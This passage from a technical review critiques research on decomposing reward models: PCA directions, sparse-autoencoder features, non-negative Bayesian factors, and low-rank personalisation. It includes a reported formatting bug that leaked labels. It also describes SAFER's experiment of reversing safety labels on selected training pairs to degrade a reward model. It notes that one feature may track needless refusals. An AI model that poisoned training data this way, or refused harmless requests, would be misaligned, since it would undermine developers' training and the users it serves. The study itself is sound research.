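Luo and colleagues call their method Decomposed Reward Models. They run both responses in each pair through a frozen backbone and subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's:

$$z = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A backbone with hidden states of 2,048 numbers yields 2,048 directions. Each can replace $w$ in the reward head, giving the researchers 2,048 different scores without training anything.

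PCA normally starts by subtracting the average difference. This step, called centring, can completely change the result. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and four pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The chosen response has the higher first coordinate in all four pairs, but the higher second coordinate in only two.

Without centring, the mean squares of the two coordinates are $(9+9+4+4)/4 = 6.5$ and 1, so the first component is the first coordinate, which has the same sign in all four choices. As a reward head, it orders every pair correctly. Centring subtracts the average, (2.5, 0), and leaves (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The variances are now 0.25 and 1, so the first component is the second coordinate, which is positive in two choices and negative in the other two. As a reward head, it orders two pairs correctly and two incorrectly,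 whichever sign it has.

Neither uncentred nor centred PCA is fitted to predict choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves every square and product of its coordinates unchanged, so reversing half the labels would not change the components that uncentred PCA finds. Centred PCA depends on the labels only through the mean it subtracts.

Luo and colleagues use the centred version. Their derivation assumes an average difference of zero, and they ran PCA with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, which subtract the mean. That is a reasonable choice for studying how preferences vary, but it weakens their argument that PCA approximates ordinary preference training. The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry objective with a penalty on large weights:

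$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(w \cdot z)] - \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

For small $w \cdot z$, the factor $1 - \sigma(w \cdot z)$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\, w \cdot z$. Writing $\mu$ for the average difference and $S$ for the average of $zz^\top$, the gradient is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu - \tfrac{1}{4} S w - 2\lambda w$$

Setting $\mu$ and the gradient to zero gives $Sw = -8\lambda w$. $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w = 0$. When the average difference is zero, then, no linear head can achieve a lower loss than calling every pair a tie. Luo and colleagues write an unspecified constant $c$ in place of the $-\tfrac{1}{4}$ and conclude that $w$ is an eigenvector of $S$, and therefore a principal component.

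If the average is kept, the solution is $w = 2(S + 8\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$, which in the example puts all the weight on the first coordinate. Bradley–Terry training therefore fits the advantage that chosen responses share, whereas centred PCA removes that advantage at the start. Luo and colleagues describe the relationship as approximate.

### How well the components predict preferences

They computed the components from about 550,000 preference pairs, including some from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Two of their three backbones, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, are finished reward models, while the third, gemma-2-9b-it, is a chat model with no reward training. They tested the heads on RewardBench and on five categories from Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a test set in which the better response depends on a stated criterion such as humour or scientific rigour.

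The table compares an ordinary reward head, trained on the same pairs and the same frozen backbone, with whichever of 100 component heads scored highest on each test (accuracy in percent):

| Test | Gemma-2B-RM, trained head | Gemma-2B-RM, best component | Llama3-8B-RM, trained head | Llama3-8B-RM, best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 73.3 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Chat Hard | 46.7 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
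| Safety | 75.9 | 74.5 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 89.9 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 98.1 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Humour | 69.0 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 95.2 |

Choosing the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates the components' scores. The RPR categories have only just over 80 examples each, so the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would score about 64%. Selection alone could therefore explain the small gains in the table, but not the 96.4% on humour.

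For both reward models, the first component had the highest overall accuracy on RewardBench. This makes sense, despite the worked case, if the advantage that chosen responses share varies a lot in size. If the four differences in that case are changed to (5, 1), (5, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the centred variances are 4 and 1, so the first component is the shared advantage again. This is probably the usual situation in a finished reward model, because reward training spreads responses out along one direction.

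### Adapting to a new preference

To fit a new preference, Luo and colleagues take a few example pairs and give each head a weight that depends on its average Bradley–Terry loss $L_i$ on them:

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so the method uses 50 components and their 50 negatives. If a component gives the chosen response a lead of 0.4 in every example, then $e^{-L}$ is 0.60 for the component and 0.40 for its negative, which leaves a net weight proportional to 0.20. If the average lead is zero, the component and its negative cancel exactly. The examples therefore determine each component's net weight and sign.

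They used five examples for each RPR category and 15 for each RewardBench category, and averaged over 20 random draws. As a control, they applied the same procedure to 100 random directions. The table shows the better of two kinds of random direction, except for gemma-2-9b-it, where they tried only one:

| Backbone | Test | Trained head | Random directions | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
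| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The components win every row. But the trained head never saw the examples, so random directions are the fairer comparison, and for Gemma-2B-RM on RPR they account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained. Much of the benefit there comes from having examples of the preference in question, whatever directions the researchers combine. (For gemma-2-9b-it, the paper's text gives the gains over the trained head as 7.8% and 26%. Those are the gains over random directions. The correct figures are about 9% and 7%.)

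Many heads aren't enough if they are too alike. An ensemble of trained heads, adapted by the same procedure, scored 72.1 on RPR with Gemma-2B-RM, barely above the single head. With only three examples, results were unstable, and using fewer components sometimes helped. Each "new preference" is a benchmark category, and fitting weights to individual people raises further questions.

### Why right angles don't give separate attributes

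PCA conveniently returns components that don't overlap, but human attributes may overlap. Suppose the backbone represents correctness and completeness as two directions of equal length, $u$ and $v$, with a cosine of 0.8 between them because correct answers are usually complete. If pairs vary equally and independently along both, PCA returns $u + v$ and $u - v$, with variances in the ratio 1.8 to 0.2. The first head rewards correctness and completeness together, while the second rewards correctness at the expense of completeness. Because $u$ and $v$ aren't at right angles, no two directions at right angles could match both attributes.

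The components also depend on which pairs are collected. Adding many safety comparisons can move a safety-related direction up the order or change where it points. When two components have equal variance, any rotation of them is equally valid, and the software returns an arbitrary one.

The results show signs of such mixing. With Gemma-2B-RM, component 9 scored highest on both user-friendliness and humour, and component 12 on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues also correlated the weights that different categories gave to the components. The correlation was about 0.87 between storytelling and humour, and −0.46 between scientific rigour and RewardBench's Chat category. They suggest that rigour may conflict with other preferences, but the negative correlation only means that different components are useful for the two categories. A response could still be both rigorous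 and pleasant to read. They did not examine what each component responded to.

### Splitting a score into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder drops the right-angle requirement. It learns a dictionary of many more directions than the hidden state has numbers, but uses only a few of them to describe any one state. An encoder computes an activation $\alpha_i$ for each feature, almost all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$ to approximate the original state. With $d_0$ for a constant vector and $e$ for the error,

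$$h = d_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i + e$$

Substituting this into the reward head gives

$$r = (w \cdot d_0 + b) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

Each feature contributes its activation multiplied by its alignment with the head. The term in brackets is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons, but the error term varies between responses and does not cancel. Suppose response A's activation is 2.0 higher than B's on a feature for worked calculations, whose alignment is 0.5, and 1.5 higher on a feature for insults, whose alignment is −0.8. Based on the features alone, A's score minus B's is $1.0 - 1.2 = -0.2$. If the error term adds 0.3 to this difference, A scores 0.1 higher than B overall. Training an autoencoder makes $e$ short on average, but even a short error can change which response scores higher if it points along $w$.

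The formula also requires the autoencoder to describe the state that the head takes as input. If it describes an earlier layer, the later layers transform the features in non-linear ways, and the score no longer splits into a sum. (Even when the sum is exact, a feature's contribution may differ from its causal effect.)

Three projects, all involving the University of Science and Technology of China, use sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds sparse autoencoder features into a reward model called SARM. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses them to inspect a reward model's training data. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them to select directions in ordinary chat models.

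| | SARM | SAFER | SparseRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Llama 3, 3B and 8B | Llama 3.2 Instruct, 1B and 3B | Gemma-2-2B-it, Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Layer | Halfway through (layer 14 in the 3B) | Three quarters through (layer 12 in the 1B) | 13, 31 and 15 |
| Features in dictionary | 49,152 (3B) or 65,536 (8B) | 16,384 | Existing public dictionaries, size not reported |
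| Features active at once | 144 or 192 | 64 | Varies |
| Source of names | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features |

### SARM: features as the only input to the score

Zhang and colleagues avoid the error term by design. They first trained an autoencoder on 50 million text sequences from the web, using the hidden state at the last token of a sentence in the hope of capturing what the whole sentence was about. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and the decoder, and attached a reward head directly to the activations:

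$$r = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i$$

The largest version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, was built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. After training on Skywork's v0.2 pairs, it scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest score in the paper's comparison. Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same pairs, scored 71.8. The comparison did not include the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

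Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, and training the autoencoder on every token instead of sentence endings gave 71.5. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the interpretable features help. But they don't report results for an ordinary reward head on the same half-length model, so it isn't clear whether the sparse features raise or lower accuracy.

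Accuracy doesn't show which features are right either. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, dictionaries 8 to 32 times the size of the hidden state scored between 62.5 and 63.9, and allowing 48 to 240 active features gave scores of 62.0 to 62.9. A researcher could therefore explain the same preferences with about 25,000 features or about 98,000 and get nearly the same benchmark score.

The researchers froze the encoder during reward training but kept training the layers below it, so a feature that responded to legal language in the original model might respond to something else in the trained one. They named the features after training, using the trained model's activations, so the names describe the finished version. But the autoencoder learned its sparse description from hidden states that the finished model no longer produces.

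They also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses. The formula guarantees this result if the feature is active mostly in good responses to safety prompts, so the test shows where the feature is active. Changing the weight also gives developers a simple way to adjust one part of the reward.

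### SAFER: finding the pairs that teach safety

Shi and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and then fitted an autoencoder to the hidden states of the finished model. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen responses ($H^+$) and all the rejected ones ($H^-$), and computed

$$s = \frac{H^+ - H^-}{H^+ + H^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average total activation across features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 800 and 200 and $C = 100$, for example, the score is $600/1100 \approx 0.55$. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

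They used these features to rank the training pairs by how strongly the chosen response looked safer than the rejected one, per token of text. To test the ranking, they reversed the labels of the top pairs and trained new reward models. These are RewardBench accuracies after reversing 5% of the labels:

| How they chose the reversed pairs | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
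| None reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing the labels of pairs chosen by the safety features lowered the safety score the most and did not lower the chat score. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs directly, reversing 5% left safety at 91.9 and lowered chat to 76.8. So the features contain information about the training data that this language model's ratings do not.

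This is good evidence that the 32 features as a group identify the pairs from which the model learns about safety, but little evidence about any one feature. Other dictionaries also work, and halving the dictionary to 8,192 features made the 5% attack stronger, with safety at 65.0.

The opposite experiment, removing the lowest-ranked pairs as probable mistakes, had smaller effects. Removing 4% raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Differences of about a point may be noise, since reversing 0.5% of the labels at random also raised the smaller model's safety score, to 93.2. But removing pairs chosen by the features worked better than removing random pairs at every level from 2% to 10%.

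### SparseRM: do the chosen features matter?

Liu, Li and colleagues leave the chat model unchanged and use autoencoders published by other researchers. They score each feature by how much more often it is active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, so a feature active in 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones scores 0.4. They take the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest, and measure how far a response's hidden state extends along each of the 256 directions. A small neural network with 512 hidden units turns these measurements into a score for the response.

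With Gemma-2-9B-it and about 1,000 training pairs per dataset, they compared several inputs to that small network (accuracy in percent):

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions come within 3 points of the selected ones on every dataset, and Luo and colleagues' control gave a similar result. This is probably because information about which response is better is spread widely through the hidden state, so a few hundred measurements in almost any directions preserve most of it. SparseRM's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its 256 features are the components of the preference.

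Liu and colleagues used each model to filter training data for a chatbot. The selected directions did slightly better than the whole hidden state, by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on red-teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that sparse features work better on text unlike the training data. But they reported the best checkpoint of each run, and differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

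SparseRM also lacks the simple sum that makes SARM easy to interpret. Its small network can combine the 256 measurements non-linearly, so it can represent interactions between features, but we can't see directly how much each feature added to the score.

### A Bayesian model with non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, learn the components and the reward together. Their model, BNRM, gives each response a list of factor activations $\theta_k$, and all responses share one list of weights $\Phi_k$:

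$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0, \quad \Phi_k \ge 0$$

Each activation and weight has a probability distribution rather than a fixed value, and training pulls these distributions towards a prior that favours values near zero. Because activations and weights can't be negative, a factor can add to a reward but never subtract from it. A rude response can only get a lower reward by scoring lower on a factor such as courtesy. This rules out some of the mixtures that make other decompositions ambiguous, such as "detail minus politeness", which would be negative for a short, polite answer.

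The method raised the RewardBench average from 64.5 to 72.5 when it started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2b-it and 40,000 pairs. It raised the score of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 93.1 to 93.6.

Duan and colleagues argue that the sparse weights suppress superficial cues. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy on easy pairs rose from 76.4% to 82.9%, but accuracy on hard pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, a figure inferred from the published average of the three difficulty levels. The model still scores the better-looking wrong answer higher in nearly two thirds of hard pairs, so it evidently relies on style.

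They report that reinforcement learning against BNRM raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 6.6 for a second Llama model. However, averaging the eight scores they list gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points.

They also state that the decomposition is mathematically unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors. They cite conditions under which this holds for non-negative factorisation in general, but it's hard to see how those conditions apply to a single reward. If two factors both have weight 1, a reward of 2 could come from activations of (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). The reward alone doesn't determine which, though the prior and the network that computes the activations may favour one of them.

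The final sum in SARM, as in ArmoRM, doesn't make the reward additive in the properties of the text, because the language model can compute interactions before the last layer. SARM's rule for keeping features sparse can also create interactions. Suppose it kept only the two strongest features, and a response activated refusal at 3 and politeness at 2. Adding a calculation that activated a third feature at 2.5 would set politeness to zero, although the text was just as polite. However, SARM's 8-billion-parameter version keeps 192 features, so it usually drops only weak ones.

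### Names given afterwards

Without labels, researchers find a component first and then look for a name that fits, whereas with labelled attributes they choose the name first and then have to check whether the head measures it. In SARM and SAFER, GPT-4o receives passages that activate a feature, along with the strength of each activation, and writes an explanation. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar task for the factors with the largest weights. The language model will produce a fluent description even when the passages share no single theme.

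SARM's published examples show that a feature's label can fit its passages loosely. GPT-4o described feature 60427 as being about communication, privacy and ethics, but one of the three passages shown for it is a routine offer to answer further questions. The passages for feature 13950, labelled "Derogatory and offensive", include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice on keeping a low profile. A sentence praising reusable code appears as an example of both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice".

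SparseRM takes its feature names from Neuronpedia instead of deriving them from the preference data. Liu and colleagues say that four of the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA are about whether statements are correct. "Wrong, untrue remarks" fits that description well, and "negation or disagreement" fits fairly well. "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "concluding or summarizing statements" fit less well.

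A feature's name can also describe the right topic and still mislead about the preference. SAFER's top-ranked feature, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, so it is much more active in the chosen, safer responses, but GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. Feature 11702, by contrast, is more active in rejected responses, but both GPT-4o and a human annotator described it as being about avoiding harm. In one published example, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a video game move because it involves stabbing, so the feature may partly track needless refusals.

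Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with people's on 500 randomly chosen features. The ratings were identical more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. This supports using GPT-4o to judge whether a feature relates to safety. But the people saw the same passages and answered the same question as GPT-4o, so their agreement can't show that the explanation covers the feature's activations on other passages.

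A stricter test would give someone only the feature's name and new responses, and ask them to predict where the feature will be active. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report such a test. The test would catch names that fit only the examples used to write them, but a feature that tracks short answers could still pass as "refusal" if most refusals in the test were short.

A decomposition can be arithmetically exact while its explanation is wrong. SARM gives a strongly negative weight to feature 34669, labelled "Risk-taking and consequences". The passages that activate this feature mostly encourage theft and fraud, and mention the consequences of getting caught only in passing. Someone who read only the label might conclude that the model penalises warnings about risk.

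## Shared and individual preferences

Principal components and sparse features are derived from the pooled choices of many people, and pooling removes information about which person preferred what. Suppose people choose a formal reply over a casual one 50% of the time. They may all be indifferent to formality, or half may always want formal replies while the other half always want casual ones. A reward model trained on the pooled pairs gives the two replies the same score in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

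*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes what a model can gain from that record. Let $p_u$ be the probability that person $u$ prefers response A to response B, and $\bar{p}$ its average over people. Someone who picks a response without knowing who will judge it can expect to be right at most $\max(\bar{p}, 1-\bar{p})$ of the time. Someone who knows the person can expect the average of $\max(p_u, 1-p_u)$ over people, which is never lower. If half the people have $p_u = 0.9$ and half have 0.1, knowing the person raises success from 50% to 90%. But if half have 0.9 and half have 0.6, A is the best guess for everyone, and success is 75% whether or not the person is known. Accuracy, the usual measure in this work, therefore detects differences between people only when they change which response a person is more likely to prefer.

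Barreto and colleagues also bound how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. For $m$ people who make $n$ choices each, the main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{W/n + B}{m}}$$

where $W$ is the average variance of the loss within one person's choices and $B$ is the variance of the average loss between people. Collecting more choices per person reduces only the part that comes from $W$. If the total $nm$ is fixed, the fraction is proportional to $W + nB$, which is smallest when each person makes one choice. But a single choice reveals almost nothing about that person's tastes, so a dataset meant for personalisation has to accept a looser bound.

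### Two datasets that record who chose

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduces feedback from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, with each rating linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. They talked with 21 language models, often about controversial or value-laden subjects. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present a larger dataset called Community Alignment, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compare both with HH-RLHF, which doesn't link choices to people:

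| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

In PRISM, no two people judged the same prompt. If one participant prefers cautious answers and another prefers blunt ones, that may be because they asked about different things. Community Alignment includes prompts that more than one person judged, so their preferences can be compared directly.

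The candidate responses also limit what can be learned about preferences. If they never differ along some direction $v$, then $v \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$ is zero for every pair, and we can't learn how anyone feels about $v$ from their choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that this is a practical problem. They surveyed 15,000 people (separate from the 3,603 annotators), who chose among responses written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

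Community Alignment used one model to write several responses at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values. In tests of this method, the share of four-response sets that included a response with traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. In another experiment, GPT-4o relabelled PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses barely moved towards the chosen value, while models trained on the more varied responses beat the untrained model about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, this experiment tests what models can learn from the candidate responses, not what people want.

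### Low-rank personalisation

Nineteen comparisons are far too few to fit 4,096 weights for one person. Low-rank methods assume that people differ in only a few ways, and write person $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y) \cdot V w_u$$

Here $e$ is the frozen backbone's hidden state (written $h$ above), $V$ has $K$ columns that everyone shares, and $w_u$ holds $K$ numbers for person $u$. With $K = 8$, $V$ contains 32,768 weights fitted to everyone's choices, and each person adds only eight more.

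*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version. Its weights are non-negative and sum to one, so each person's reward is a weighted average of $K$ shared rewards. If the columns stand for detail and warmth, someone might have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the method can't represent a person who dislikes detail unless another column rewards brevity. With a single column, everyone has a weight of 1 and the same reward. For a new person, the method keeps $V$ fixed and fits only $w_u$.

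Bose and colleagues used hidden states from a Skywork reward model to compare LoRe with an ordinary reward head that ignores who made each choice. On PRISM, LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy and the ordinary head 62.5%. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by 40 paid workers, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, they were 93.8% and 86.4%. But each simulated user's taste was a weighted average of ten reward models, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes, so this last result shows only that LoRe works when its assumptions hold.

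*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows each person's weights on the shared reward functions to be positive or negative. Questions for a new person are chosen to reduce uncertainty about that person's weights, and 15 such questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones. The method needs several people's opinions of the same pair, which PRISM lacks, so language models simulated the missing annotations. With these labels, using more than six shared reward functions brought little improvement, but that number may fit real people less well than the simulated annotators.

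They also ran a trial with 28 volunteers, who each judged 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, volunteers chose between a GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it, and they preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The volunteers clearly liked the changes, but they would also have preferred changes that nearly everyone likes. Showing each volunteer some answers tailored to somebody else would have revealed how much of the gain came from matching individual preferences.

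Low-rank methods also need data from people whose preferences differ enough, a condition that *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies formally. If everyone values brevity twice as much as formality, a method can learn only that one combination from their choices. It can't separate the two preferences, as it would need to for a later user who wants the opposite mix.

### A formatting fault in LoRe's code

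When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code on PRISM, it predicted about 98% of held-out choices correctly. They traced this to the code storing each chosen response as a plain string and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected text reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets. The held-out pairs had the same fault, so testing on them couldn't expose it.

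After they formatted both responses identically, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. (In work on personalisation, "base reward model" means the finished reward model that supplies the hidden states, here Skywork's.) The columns of $V$ also no longer all converged on the direction that encoded the formatting. They also corrected the code's option to pull $V$ towards Skywork's reward head, which had actually pulled it towards a column of weights from an internal layer.

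Eldagla and colleagues measured the 98% themselves, and Bose and colleagues never published such a figure. Eldagla and colleagues say private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the fault affected the published accuracies, but they don't explain why these were so much lower than 98%. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71.0% both for people in the training data and for new people with about four examples each. A formatting cue would work equally well for both groups, but a good shared basis might too.

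### Separating the population from the person

Even without the fault, an accurate personalised model doesn't show that people differ, because $V w_u$ mixes what a person has in common with everyone else and what is peculiar to them. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits the weights:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Everyone shares the population term $\bar{w}$, while each person $u$ has their own deviation $\delta_u$. Both can be positive or negative. Training maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood with separate penalties on the sizes of $V\bar{w}$ and $V\delta_u$. After training, setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed.

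The researchers fitted everything to saved hidden states from the frozen Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which kept the project's GPU bill under $15. For Community Alignment, they used 200 people with at least 50 English preference pairs each and a median of 225. They held out whole conversation turns for testing and repeated the fits with five random seeds and between 1 and 20 columns. These are the results with five or more columns:

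| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | Not fitted | 0.640 | |
| LoRe, corrected code | 0.995 | 0.61 | −0.032 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 0.725 | 0.67 | +0.030 |

LoRe fitted its training pairs almost perfectly and did worse on new ones, the usual sign of overfitting. With one column, it had little capacity to memorise and almost matched the base model.

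The gain from Reward Basis Decomposition came entirely from preferences that people share. Removing every personal term changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six pairs in 9,010. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than the direction fitted to another person chosen at random.

Eldagla and colleagues checked several possible explanations. The penalty on deviations might have been too strong, but removing it made no difference. Training still stopped when the validation loss levelled off, which may also have kept the deviations small. The personal terms also didn't help for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. For 60 people who were not in the training data, the population direction alone had an accuracy of 0.666, compared with 0.638 for the base model. Fitting a deviation to five of a new person's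 pairs lowered accuracy to 0.654, and fitting it to 50 pairs gave only 0.661.

### Whether the method could have found personal preferences

A null result like this is informative only if the method would have detected personal preferences had they been there. Eldagla and colleagues first tested it on 60 synthetic people. Each had positive weights on some concepts and negative weights on others, and all of them judged the same 1,200 responses. For 37% of the response pairs, at least two people made opposite choices. These are the accuracies on one split of the data:

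| Direction used to predict a person's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 0.48 |
| One direction for everyone | 0.52 |
| Another person's fitted direction | 0.58 |
| The person's own fitted direction | 0.91 |
| The person's true direction | 1.00 |

Everyone needed to judge the same pool of responses. If each person had instead judged responses tailored to them, one shared direction could have succeeded by detecting tailored text.

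They then planted a preference in PRISM's real hidden states. For each pair of responses, they removed any difference along a chosen direction, then added a signal in that direction for one group of people and in the opposite direction for another. Each person had 15 pairs, and accuracy rose from 0.54 with no signal to 0.83 when the signal was half as long as a typical difference between two responses. So PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a preference of that strength.

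Both planted preferences were easy to find, however. In the synthetic population, a single column with weights of either sign reached 0.89, which suggests that most of the disagreement lay along one axis. A signal half the length of a typical difference is also large, because in 4,096 dimensions a difference extends on average only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction. The signal was therefore about 32 times larger than the variation it replaced. The published results include no weaker signal except zero.

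Eldagla and colleagues say that their controls don't rule out weaker or differently encoded individual preferences, and that the null result applies only to what their method can recover with this representation, this type of model and the available data. Even in the synthetic tests, the method matched only about half the people to their own direction.

Real differences could also go undetected for other reasons. The method gives each person one set of weights for all prompts, so it can't represent someone who wants short answers for work and detailed ones about history. Selecting English pairs removed most of Community Alignment, including much of the variation between countries. Skywork's training may have discarded features that divide people, since it rewarded only those that helped to predict a single set of labels. If people prefer the same responses and differ only in how strongly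 they prefer them, that difference would not affect accuracy.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They retrain the whole backbone, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, and represent each person's tastes as a probability distribution that narrows as evidence accumulates. Training also gives less influence to comparisons on which a person's likely tastes imply conflicting rewards. Their method outperformed LoRe and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues on three benchmarks, including PRISM. Retraining the backbone may recover differences that a frozen one has lost. But Reward Basis Decomposition also beat LoRe, by 0.062, with personal terms that contributed nothing, so beating LoRe doesn't show that personalization helped. A better test of personalization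 would be to replace each person's weights with the population average, or with another person's, and see whether accuracy falls.

### What the shared direction contains

If the personal terms add nothing, the population direction $V\bar{w}$ is the part worth studying. In a separate fit on one split of the data, it predicted 63.3% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 59.0% for Skywork's reward head, and 70.5% on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6%. Length doesn't explain its success on Community Alignment, where choosing the response with more words is right only 50.8% of the time.

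The two directions are almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment, yet their scores have correlations of 0.63 and 0.75. This is possible because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and suppose that responses vary independently along the two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1. The correlation between the two scores is

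$$\frac{9 - 1}{9 + 1} = 0.8$$

because the first coordinate, on which both directions agree, dominates both scores.

Researchers can know what a direction predicts without knowing where it points. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37. But their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted choices about equally well. Naming a direction by its angle to other directions therefore relies on a property that is much less reproducible than its scores.

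"Shared" also means shared among the people in one dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, worse than Skywork's original head. The two datasets differ in their people, prompts and candidate responses, and any of these differences could explain the result.

### Attribute names that depend on the writer

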